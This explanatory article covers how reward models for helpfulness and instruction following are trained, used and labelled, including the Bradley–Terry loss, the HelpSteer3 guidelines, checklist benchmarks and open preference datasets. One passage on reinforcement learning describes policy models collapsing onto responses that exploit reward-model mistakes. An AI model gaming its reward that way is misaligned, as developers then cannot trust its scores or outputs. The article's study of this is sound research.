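# Reward models for helpfulness and for instruction following: what open scorers are trained on and what they reward

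## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, with higher scores meaning better responses. Developers of large language models (programs that generate text one token, or word fragment, at a time) use these scores to choose between answers, select training data and train other models. Reward models became widely known with ChatGPT, whose developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then use its scores to train the chat model.

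Of the many public reward models, some score general helpfulness, meaning which of two answers a person would judge better overall. Others score instruction following, meaning whether an answer did what the prompt asked, such as staying under 100 words or avoiding jargon. The two overlap, but a warm, well-informed answer of 300 words still fails a 100-word limit. Both kinds of model can be trained with the same procedure.

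That procedure usually starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to compare answers than to grade them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two answers.

### From a preference pair to a loss

Each training example is a preference pair, made up of a prompt and two responses. A labeller has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The labeller may be a paid annotator, an expert, a language model or an automatic check.

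A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, called the base model, whose final layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the standard design, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers replace that layer with a small one that has a single output. They feed in the prompt and the response as one text, and the new layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token. The network processes text from left to right, so only the state at the last token reflects the whole response.

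Training also needs a rule that links two scores to a labeller's choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, and which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives:

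P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores the chosen response at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.2. The difference is 1, the sigmoid of 1 gives the labeller's choice a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

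| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Push on the score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the probability. It sets how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart in the next weight update. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap have little effect, so most of the change comes from pairs that it gets wrong or barely gets right. Developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting, though Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that more than one pass can help.

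The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability (0.73) and the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing, and Zhao proves that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If 5 is added to the score of every response to one prompt and 40 is subtracted from the score of every response to another, the model fits the data equally well. So a score of 1.2 for a poem and 0.9 for some tax advice doesn't show that the poem is better, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Some developers shift all scores after training so that a set of reference answers averages zero. This fixes one overall constant but doesn't change the offsets between prompts.

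A comparison that records only which response was chosen also omits how much better it was. If annotators recorded the strength of their preference, developers can include it in the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the sigmoid, so that stronger preferences required a wider gap between the two scores. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the whole loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This worked better than the margin in the paper's tests.

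### Other kinds of scorer, and what they cost

Some reward models learn from grades. Annotators grade each response on its own, often on a five-point scale, and the model learns to predict the grade by minimising the squared error. If the annotators gave a 3 and the model predicts 2.2, the loss is 0.64. The scores from this kind of regression model are tied to the grading scale, so a developer can compare them across prompts as far as the annotators kept to one standard. But grades miss some differences between responses. Wang and colleagues collected both grades and comparisons for the same responses, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades, the annotators still consistently preferred one response. On a standard benchmark, the best regression model trained on these data scored within half a point of the best Bradley–Terry model trained on them from scratch. A Bradley–Terry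 model that started from the regression model scored higher than both, so the two kinds of label seem to contain partly different information.

A generative reward model keeps the ability to write. It produces an assessment in words first, and a program then extracts the score or verdict from the text. An LLM judge works in the same way but is a general language model that nobody trained for this particular job; a prompt tells it how to grade. Lambert reproduces a well-known example, which asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard length. A developer can read those criteria and edit them. A Bradley–Terry model offers no such place to look. (For mathematics and similar tasks there are also outcome and process reward models, which estimate whether a final answer or a single step of reasoning is correct.)

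A reward model with a single numerical output is faster than one that writes out its judgement, because it handles the whole text in one forward pass (one run through the network). Generating text takes a further run for every token, and each run can start only after the previous one finishes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats scoring as requiring considerably less computation than generation. *Think Twice* (2025) measured 0.015 seconds for a scalar reward model with seven billion parameters on two H100 processors. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) narrows the gap by replacing most of the written reasoning with compressed internal steps, which cut the number of generated steps about ninefold and made judging six to seven times faster on an optimised server.

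It is less clear whether the slower scorers are worth the extra time. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail the conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks. *Think Twice* argues the opposite, that scalar models reach a limit that a judge can exceed with a second round of reasoning, and that a noisy reward harms reinforcement learning more than a slow one. The base model also matters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports getting a good generative reward model only after switching from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the base of its Bradley–Terry scorer, to a model already trained to reason before answering.

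### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy model, which is the model that writes the answers, generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the response with the highest score. This does not change the policy model, but each answer requires N generations and N scorings. Only the order of the scores affects which response the user sees.

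Filtering data applies the same step before training. In rejection sampling, a developer generates many responses to each of many prompts (Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more per prompt as typical), keeps those with high scores, and fine-tunes the policy model on them. In Lambert's toy example with five prompts and four responses each, keeping the best response to each prompt gives one training example per prompt, while keeping the five highest scores overall gives two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth. The second method relies on scores being comparable across prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the offsets between prompts arbitrary, so a whole type of request could drop out of the training data for no good reason.

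Reinforcement learning uses the scores most intensively. The policy model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. Zhao shows that the ideal result for a given prompt is the starting model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then rescaled to sum to one. If the starting model gave equal probability to the two earlier responses, which scored 1.2 and 0.2, training should make the first about 2.7 times as likely as the second with β at 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β at 0.1.

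A weak penalty therefore turns a modest difference in score into a near-certain choice, even when the difference comes from a mistake in the reward model. Zhao warns that without the penalty a policy model can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit such mistakes. The size of the gaps between scores matters as well as the ranking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Razin and colleagues in which a more accurate reward model did not necessarily train a better policy model if its scores varied little over the responses that the policy model produced. Malik and colleagues add that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy model descend from different base models. For these reasons, a reward model that does well in best-of-N may still work poorly in reinforcement learning.

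### What "open" can cover

Developers call a reward model open when they have released some part of it, and each part has a different use. The weights, which are the network's learned numbers, let anyone score their own responses and probe for odd behaviour. The preference data let others read what the labellers compared and train a new reward model from a different base model. The labelling guidelines are the instructions labellers received, and are often the only written statement of what "better" meant. The licence determines whether a company may use any of this in a product.

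Releases seldom include everything. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists open data for PRM800K, a collection of graded steps in mathematical solutions, and only code for AgentV-RL, a verifier. DeepSeek-GRM counts as open although its developers trained it partly on in-house data. Wang and colleagues released more than most. They published their preference data under a licence that permits commercial use with attribution, along with the weights of the resulting reward model, and included the annotators' guidelines in an appendix.

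### Where the target comes from

The loss contains the difference between two scores and has no term for helpfulness, accuracy or respect for a word limit, so what the model learns to reward depends on the comparisons. If the label on every pair were reversed, the same code would train a model that favours the responses annotators rejected. If the chosen response in every pair kept a word limit and the rejected one broke it, the same code would train a model to score compliance with word limits, whatever its developer called it.

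The pairs also give only partial information about what annotators value. In Zhao's medical example, the annotator chose a more cautious answer over a shorter one that omitted a critical caveat. That label does not show how much the annotator valued caution, or how they would judge two longer answers. The choice of rejected responses matters as much. If they are all plainly bad, the model may learn to detect poor formatting but not subtle falsehoods.

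The base model helps determine the scores that the comparison pairs leave open. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on identical preference data with identical settings. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions favored words about love and relationships. The same difference was already present in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave to these words before any reward training. The gap between the reward models was widest early in training, then narrowed until about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000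 pairs or more to bring the two close together, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. These one-word tests do not measure how much the base model affects the score of a full-length response.

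## What "helpfulness" and "instruction following" mean to the people who label data

*HelpSteer3-Preference* includes NVIDIA's full annotation guidelines, along with more than 40,000 response pairs that human annotators compared. The guidelines define helpfulness in detail and treat instruction following as a specific part of it.

### The HelpSteer3 guidelines

Annotators read a conversation that ends with two alternative responses. They rate each response from 1 to 5 on five axes and explain the helpfulness rating in a short paragraph. They then choose the response they prefer and mark it as slightly better, better or much better. If both responses are very poor, they can reject the pair.

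| Axis | What annotators rate | Role in the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness/Overall | How well the response serves the request as a whole | Main basis for the choice and its strength |
| Correctness/Completeness | Whether the statements are true and the response covers everything required | Next in priority: instruction following, then factual accuracy |
| Coherence/Clarity | Whether the response is consistent, readable and free of repetition | Next after correctness |
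| Succinct/Verbose | Length, relative to what the prompt called for | Usually none, except in a tie |
| Simple/Complex | Reading level | Usually none, except in a tie |

"Helpfulness/Overall" summarizes the other four axes and any quality they miss. NVIDIA reserves a 5 for a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". The gap between the two helpfulness ratings determines the strength of the preference: up to one point for "slightly better", one to two for "better", and two or more for "much better". These ranges overlap, so an annotator can label a gap of exactly two points "better" or "much better".

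When judging correctness, annotators first consider which response best fulfils everything the prompt asked for, then which contains less false or misleading information. If the user asked for a table and got a bulleted list, NVIDIA counts that as a failure to follow instructions, which it treats as more serious than untidy formatting.

Annotators weigh violations by their impact rather than their number. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. A response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong rates higher than one that names England and gets both right, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner. The same principle applies to responses in the wrong language. If the prompt is in Chinese, a response in English loses two points for coherence and one in Japanese loses four, since NVIDIA assumes that users can read English.

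Length should rarely matter on its own, because padding already lowers a response's score for coherence and missing content lowers its score for correctness. But when two responses seem tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one. In practice, they mentioned length fairly often. NVIDIA's keyword search found words such as "concise" or "detailed" in 31.2% of their written reasons, compared with 49.4% for words about correctness. Length may not have decided those cases, since an annotator who asks for more detail may be objecting to missing information.

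### Three uses of "instruction following"

In HelpSteer3, instruction following is one part of correctness. Other researchers use the phrase for nearly everything a good assistant does, or for something much narrower.

In the broad use, "following instructions" means almost the same as "being helpful". This use appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. The researchers told labellers that a helpful output should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task". This included answering the question a user meant to ask, even if it was worded wrongly, and asking for clarification when an instruction was too confusing. Instructions could also be implicit, so a prompt containing only the opening line of a story about a wise frog counted as a request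 to continue the story.

Ouyang and colleagues treated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as separate criteria and changed their order of priority during the project. Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, including the data for the reward model, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also had to guess what other people intended, since most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

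Anthropic's early account of helpfulness is similar. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that an assistant should clearly attempt the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, and ask for any details it needs. Ideally, it should also redirect ill-informed requests. Their example is a user who wants to build a website in assembly language, a low-level language poorly suited to the job. They too treated honesty and harmlessness as separate aims.

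Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers who compared responses decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It gave selected workers more detailed advice: the assistant should help as a friend or a subject expert would, and workers could test its helpfulness by asking for a summary in "exactly two bullet points". So Anthropic, like NVIDIA, counted following a stated format as part of being helpful. With so much left to intuition, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%.

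A second use covers only what the prompt and its context state. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that judge instruction following, takes this approach. It splits each instruction into a checklist of constraints drawn from the user's messages and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A constraint can concern length, format, tone, content or a role the model should play. The checklist can't contain vague items such as "your response must be correct". Annotators mark each constraint as "followed" or "not followed", and any omission or error means "not followed".

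The narrowest use of "instruction following" covers only constraints that a program can check. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test of this kind with about 500 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. They chose such constraints because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and an LLM judge may be biased. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added 58 harder constraints, including one that requires a response to contain two statements for every question. They wrote a verifier function for each, a short program that checks whether a response meets the constraint.

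Even checking a response with a program requires some conventions. Pyatkin and colleagues report a strict score for the response as written and a loose score that ignores certain formatting marks and the first or last line, where a model often adds a greeting or an offer of further help. Many constraints that look precise are also hard for a program to check. Wen and colleagues give the example of ten titles with no more than eight words each. Counting the words is easy, but the program must first identify which parts of the response are titles.

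### Turning constraints into a score

Once each constraint has a yes or a no, the simplest score is the share that the response meets:

constraint score = constraints met / constraints stated

A response that meets four of five constraints scores 0.8. To score a model over a set of prompts, a developer can average these scores or pool all the constraints and calculate the fraction met. *InFoBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark built on checklists, uses pooling. Suppose a model meets one of two constraints in one prompt and all eight in another. The average score is 0.75, but the pooled score is 0.9 (9 of 10) because the longer checklist has more weight.

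Counting also gives every constraint within a prompt the same weight. If a prompt asks for a reply in Spanish, in two paragraphs, without bullet points, a response in English that meets the other two constraints scores 2/3, while a single paragraph of Spanish with bullet points scores 1/3. A user who reads only Spanish would still prefer the Spanish response.

Wen and colleagues avoid such trade-offs with a Pareto rule, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One response beats another only if it is no worse on every constraint and better on at least one. If a response gets 1 for each constraint it meets and 0 for each it misses, then B beats A when:

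B(k) ≥ A(k) for every constraint k, and B(k) > A(k) for at least one k

Under this rule, neither response to the Spanish prompt beats the other. The rule leaves some pairs unranked, but the rest can be ranked with certainty because doing so doesn't require weighing language against number of paragraphs.

Two people then reviewed each remaining pair. They removed it if both responses broke the same constraint but the response meant to be worse broke it less badly. They also removed it if that response was better in some way unrelated to the instructions, such as writing quality. About 71% of the pairs remained. This kind of benchmark can test whether a judge notices violations, but it excludes by design cases where following the instructions conflicts with other kinds of quality.

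### A case the guidelines do not settle

Suppose a user supplies a news article about a medical trial and asks for a summary in three bullets, under 50 words, with no numbers. Response A is accurate and includes the main finding, that the drug did not work, but it has four bullets and 70 words. Response B meets all three requirements but leaves out that finding.

| Requirement | Response A | Response B |
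|---|---|---|
| Three bullets | No | Yes |
| Under 50 words | No | Yes |
| No figures | Yes | Yes |
| **Score on the three limits** | **1/3** | **3/3** |
| Summarise the article | Yes | No, on a strict reading |
| **Score with the task included** | **2/4** | **3/4** |

On the three limits alone, B wins under both methods because it has the higher score and is at least as good as A on every limit and better on two. A program could produce the same result by counting bullets and words and searching for numbers.

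But Wen and colleagues also count the basic task as a constraint, and their annotators must fail a response for any omission. A summary of a trial that leaves out the result has arguably failed the task. B still leads by 3/4 to 2/4, but A is now better on one constraint, so neither wins under the Pareto rule. The outcome depends on whether the checklist includes the task and how strictly the annotator reads "summarise".

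The HelpSteer3 guidelines don't resolve the case either. Instruction following comes first within correctness, which favours B if "everything the prompt asked for" means the three limits. Under one rule, B is "much better" because it follows all the instructions and A does not. Under another, an entirely correct answer is "much better" than one with a major mistake. An annotator could use that rule to choose A by taking "correct" to mean factually accurate and counting the missing result as a major mistake. The football example also favours A, since it gives the most weight to the main thing the user wanted to know.

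The overall rating leaves the same choice to the annotator. One careful annotator might rate A at 4 and B at 2 because B misses the point of the article. Another might reverse those ratings because A ignored the user's clear limits. A third might give both a 3 and slightly prefer B because it is shorter. NVIDIA discards pairs on which annotators disagree too widely, so a case like this might never reach the training data. Wen and colleagues might also drop it, because the response that breaks the limits is better in another way. If both drop such cases, neither dataset could be used to train or test a scorer on conflicts between the two targets.

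### False premises, refusals and conflicting instructions

Projects that broadly agree on how an assistant should behave can still classify that behaviour differently. For example, Anthropic's suggestions for testing harmlessness include asking why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. A good assistant should reply that nobody should put screws in pasta. Ouyang and colleagues also wanted assistants to correct false premises, but they classified this as truthfulness.

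NVIDIA moved its checkbox for false premises from correctness in the *HelpSteer2* guidelines (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) to coherence in HelpSteer3. Annotators now tick it only if ignoring the mistake makes the response confusing or misleading. The rules for choosing between responses still deal with false premises under correctness. These headings matter when a developer selects data by label. For example, someone who trains only on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons could miss many examples in which the assistant corrects the user.

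Checklists work badly when an instruction contains a false premise. If the checklist contains the item "explains why screws are important", a response that corrects the user fails it, while an invented explanation passes. A program that checks only for a 50-word limit would accept both answers. Wen and colleagues reduced the checklist problem by removing instructions with unreasonable or inconsistent constraints.

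HelpSteer3 annotators mark down an "unwarranted refusal", but a response that declines for a good reason can still earn the top helpfulness rating if it gives useful context and explains why. The guidelines also tell annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and any prompt that requests unsafe content, whatever the user's purpose. This excludes even a novelist's question about how a character could build a bomb. The data should therefore contain few of the refusals that matter most for safety.

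Askell and colleagues put the refusal of dangerous requests under harmlessness, and they limit the duty to help to requests that aren't harmful. On a checklist, a refusal normally fails the basic task, unless the system prompt requires it. For example, one constraint in Wen and colleagues' taxonomy requires the model to refuse questions about religion, so refusing them is the only way to follow the instructions. Verifier functions can't distinguish refusals from real answers, so a response to the request for a summary that consisted of three short bullets, all refusals, would pass every check on bullets, words and numbers.

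The definitions differ most clearly when a system prompt conflicts with the user's request. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks on why Algiers is the best place for a holiday. Wen and colleagues rank system prompts above user prompts, so they prefer the one-sentence response, although several LLM judges chose the other.

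HelpSteer3's guidelines contain no rule for this conflict. They define helpfulness by what the user was looking for, which gives annotators a reason to choose the longer answer. The InstructGPT paper's definition emphasizes the user's intention, which also supports that choice. A developer who relies on a system prompt to control a product would want the opposite label. A program could check whether a response follows either set of instructions, but someone would first have to decide which set applies.

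### One quality or two?

The best argument for treating helpfulness and instruction following as one quality is that users give instructions to get more useful responses. People set a word limit because a longer text would be less useful to them, so a response that ignores the limit is less helpful. Judging whether a response follows an instruction also requires some understanding of the instruction's purpose, so a checklist that covers the whole request ends up including helpfulness. *InFoBench*, for example, includes a request for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of the yes/no questions on its checklist is whether the questionnaire would be helpful for that purpose.

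Some evidence supports this view. In *HelpSteer2*, helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, but only 0.498 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on overall preferences, and this single signal improved both helpfulness and instruction following. The finished models followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did.

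Neither result shows that helpfulness and instruction following are the same. The correctness rating in *HelpSteer2* covers factual accuracy as well as completeness, so the high correlation may mostly reflect factual errors. GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so almost any sensible feedback could have improved it in both respects.

The argument for rating instruction following separately from helpfulness is that an overall rating lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and some constraints don't allow that. A program that expects data in a particular format can't use a paragraph, however good it is. In a mild example from the *HelpSteer2* guidelines, a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, with a plus sign before each item. The sample response uses a different marker and breaks off mid-word, yet it receives 3 out of 4 for both helpfulness and correctness.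 That grade is reasonable for a person who wants advice about eczema, but it would mislead a developer whose software looks for the plus signs.

Agreement rates from Wen and colleagues' project and InstructGPT don't establish that annotators agree more easily on constraints, which would support separation. Two annotators in Wen and colleagues' project initially gave the same verdict 92% of the time, while InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. These figures aren't comparable because responses in Wen and colleagues' project met about three quarters of the constraints, so annotators would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was a more modest 0.67.

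Pyatkin and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They further trained an eight-billion-parameter language model with rewards for meeting constraints that a program could check. Its score on IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its results in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so the training did not simply make the model worse at everything. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Models trained on constraints tend to obey the rule about words at the expense of the recipe, while many other models favor the recipe over the rule.

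This experiment shows that the narrowest form of instruction following can improve while general quality gets worse. It is weaker evidence about the broader forms, because a full checklist would also have an item for the recipe. Still, a developer can combine two separate labels into one score, but can't recover them from a single overall preference. Ouyang and colleagues collected both kinds of label in their evaluations. Labellers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered separate yes/no questions about whether it attempted the right task and whether it satisfied the stated constraint. With this scheme, labellers would mark down the two summaries of the medical trial for different faults, and a developer could decide which fault mattered more.

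## How the open datasets for general helpfulness were made

Most open datasets for general helpfulness keep only one judgment for each pair of responses. What that judgment means depends on where the prompts came from, which models wrote the responses, who labelled them and with what instructions, how the dataset's makers settled disagreements, and what they left out.

### The datasets and their labellers

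The earliest datasets relied on cheap or free human judgments. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced HH-RLHF in 2022, and volunteers built OpenAssistant in 2023. SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) used votes on Reddit comments. In late 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human labellers. NVIDIA used human labellers for its HelpSteer series, but trained and tested them first and reviewed their work. Skywork-Preference, released by Skywork AI in 2024, combines selected pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer2. The largest collection is SynPref-40M, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled from more than 40 public sources.

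Counts marked with an asterisk in the table come from *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). These counts are for the paper's filtered versions of the datasets, so the original releases differ in size.

| Dataset | Size | Labeller | Stated target | A reward model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 115,000 pairs* | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness and harmlessness | NVIDIA's Llama 3 70B test model |
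| SHP (2022) | 93,000 pairs* | Reddit voters | None; more votes wins | RLHFlow's Llama 3 8B model, with other data |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | – | Volunteers | General quality of replies | NVIDIA's Llama 3 70B test model |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 64,000 prompts, 340,000 pairs* | GPT-4 | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | UltraRM-13B, with other data |
| Nectar (2023) | – | GPT-4 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Starling-RM-34B |
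| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 prompts with two rated responses; 7,118 preference pairs | About 1,000 US annotators | Helpfulness, plus four other ratings | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward |
| Skywork-Preference (2024) | 80,000 pairs | People and language models | Inherited from its sources | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs, including ties | More than 6,400 annotators | Overall helpfulness | NVIDIA's English and multilingual models |
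| SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million pairs, 26 million used | Fewer than 20 people, language models and reward models | Criteria written for each pair | Skywork-Reward-V2 |

NVIDIA's comparison of earlier datasets, which covers OpenAssistant and Nectar, gives no sizes for them.

The datasets from before 2025 are mostly no longer used on their own as training data. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and the first HelpSteer had already become less relevant for training the best-aligned models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes the low quality of HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant to weak response models and limited quality control, though NVIDIA has an interest in that judgment because its own data comes out best in the comparison.

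In 2026 the older sets are used mainly to build newer datasets and models. Skywork-Preference supplied the starting data for Skywork-Reward-V2, whose first stage also used Preference 700K, a mixture of eight older sources. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models therefore depend partly on comparisons from 2024 or earlier. NVIDIA also used conversations from HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant to train a model that wrote some of the text in HelpSteer2.

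### Where the prompts and responses come from

SHP's examples come from 18 Reddit forums, such as askbaking, askengineers and changemyview. Each consists of a post and two top-level comments, and the comment with more votes counts as the better one. Nobody told the voters to look for helpfulness, so what they reward can depend on the forum. On changemyview, where people invite others to argue against an opinion, they may reward a persuasive argument or just a popular one.

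UltraFeedback took its prompts from a wider range of sources, including ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 also came from ShareGPT. NVIDIA added some of its own for business tasks such as summarising documents. It then grouped the prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly from them, and had a language model grade each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5. It gave prompts with the top grade twice the weight of the others, because realistic requests often contain several requirements. This should give a reward model more training examples with multi-part instructions, although the label still records overall quality.

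NVIDIA took the general and science prompts for HelpSteer3 from WildChat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations that runs to April 2024. It took the programming and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, which ends a year earlier.

| Part of HelpSteer3 | Pairs | Share | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | None |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | 12.2% | A relevant degree |
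| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language |

The code part covers 14 programming languages and is 38% Python, and the multilingual part covers 13 human languages and is 30% Chinese. NVIDIA did not combine the categories, so the set has no programming questions asked in Korean, for example.

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to build competing models, so NVIDIA removed ChatGPT's side of every conversation. Where a prompt included earlier turns, other models wrote replacement replies. This can produce odd conversations, since the user's next message was written in response to ChatGPT's original reply, but NVIDIA inspected about a hundred and judged the problem rare.

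Annotators compared responses from 17 models licensed for commercial use, ranging in size from Google's Gemma (2 billion parameters) to NVIDIA's own Nemotron 4 (340 billion). Two different models answered each prompt. HH-RLHF, by contrast, contains responses from early versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Using better models to generate responses can change what helpfulness labels measure, even if the definition of helpfulness stays the same. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, as described earlier, track correctness far more closely than coherence. The gap was narrower in the first HelpSteer, which used a weaker model, with correlations of 0.85 for correctness and 0.63 for coherence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap widened because nearly all the newer responses were coherent, averaging about 3.6 out of 4 for coherence, so helpfulness ratings depended more on factual accuracy. The prompts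 and annotators also changed, so the models may not fully explain the difference. Still, a reward model can learn little about rambling from a dataset with no rambling responses.

### Who labels, and with what instructions

GPT-4 made labelling cheap enough to cover hundreds of thousands of pairs. For UltraFeedback, four different models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated the answers on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. UltraFeedback was unusual in rating instruction following separately, but a developer loses that distinction by reducing the ratings to one preferred response for Bradley–Terry training.

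*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives two reasons to distrust such labels. GPT-4 picked the right response in only 86% of the comparisons in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, and it tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. A reward model trained on its labels can pick up both weaknesses.

NVIDIA instead hired more people with each dataset. The first HelpSteer used about 200 annotators, HelpSteer2 about 1,000 in the United States, and HelpSteer3 more than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions. Americans made up 57% of the annotators for general prompts but 25% for code, where another 35% came from India and Egypt.

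Besides following the general guidelines, the code annotators had to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed established style rules. A correct but uncommented program could therefore rank below a better-documented one. This suits a company that maintains software for years, but it differs from rewarding code for passing a set of tests. NVIDIA allowed all annotators to check facts with a search engine but prohibited them from using language models.

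The firms that supplied the annotators may also have affected how strong the recorded preferences are. Scale AI managed the general, science and code groups, whose verdicts cluster around "better" for one response or the other. A second firm, Translated, managed the multilingual group, whose verdicts cluster around a tie. NVIDIA suspects that Scale AI trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements, but notes that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses. NVIDIA's training loss weights each pair by the strength of the preference, so if the firms' practices explain the gap, pairs from Scale AI have more influence on the reward model for a reason unrelated to the quality of the responses.

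### How HelpSteer3 turns several judgements into one label

Three to five annotators judge each pair in HelpSteer3 independently. Each chooses a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and zero isn't an option. NVIDIA then applies these rules:

1. If any annotator says that neither response is valid, drop the pair.
2. Keep the three judgements that are closest to one another.
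3. If those three span more than two points, drop the pair.
4. Otherwise, average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

The second and third rows below come from Wang and colleagues, who used the same method for the preference part of HelpSteer2. The first and last rows are invented examples.

| Judgements | Closest three | Span | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.67 | Second response "better" (2) |
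| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Tie (0) |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | – | Dropped |
| −2, −1, 1 | −2, −1, 1 | 3 | – | Dropped |

In the first row, one annotator thought the first response much better, but that opinion doesn't affect the final label. In the second, two of three annotators slightly preferred the first response, but the average rounds to zero. NVIDIA includes such ties in the release and in the count of 40,476 pairs, but doesn't train on them. The last row has the same two-to-one majority with slightly stronger preferences, and NVIDIA leaves the pair out of the release.

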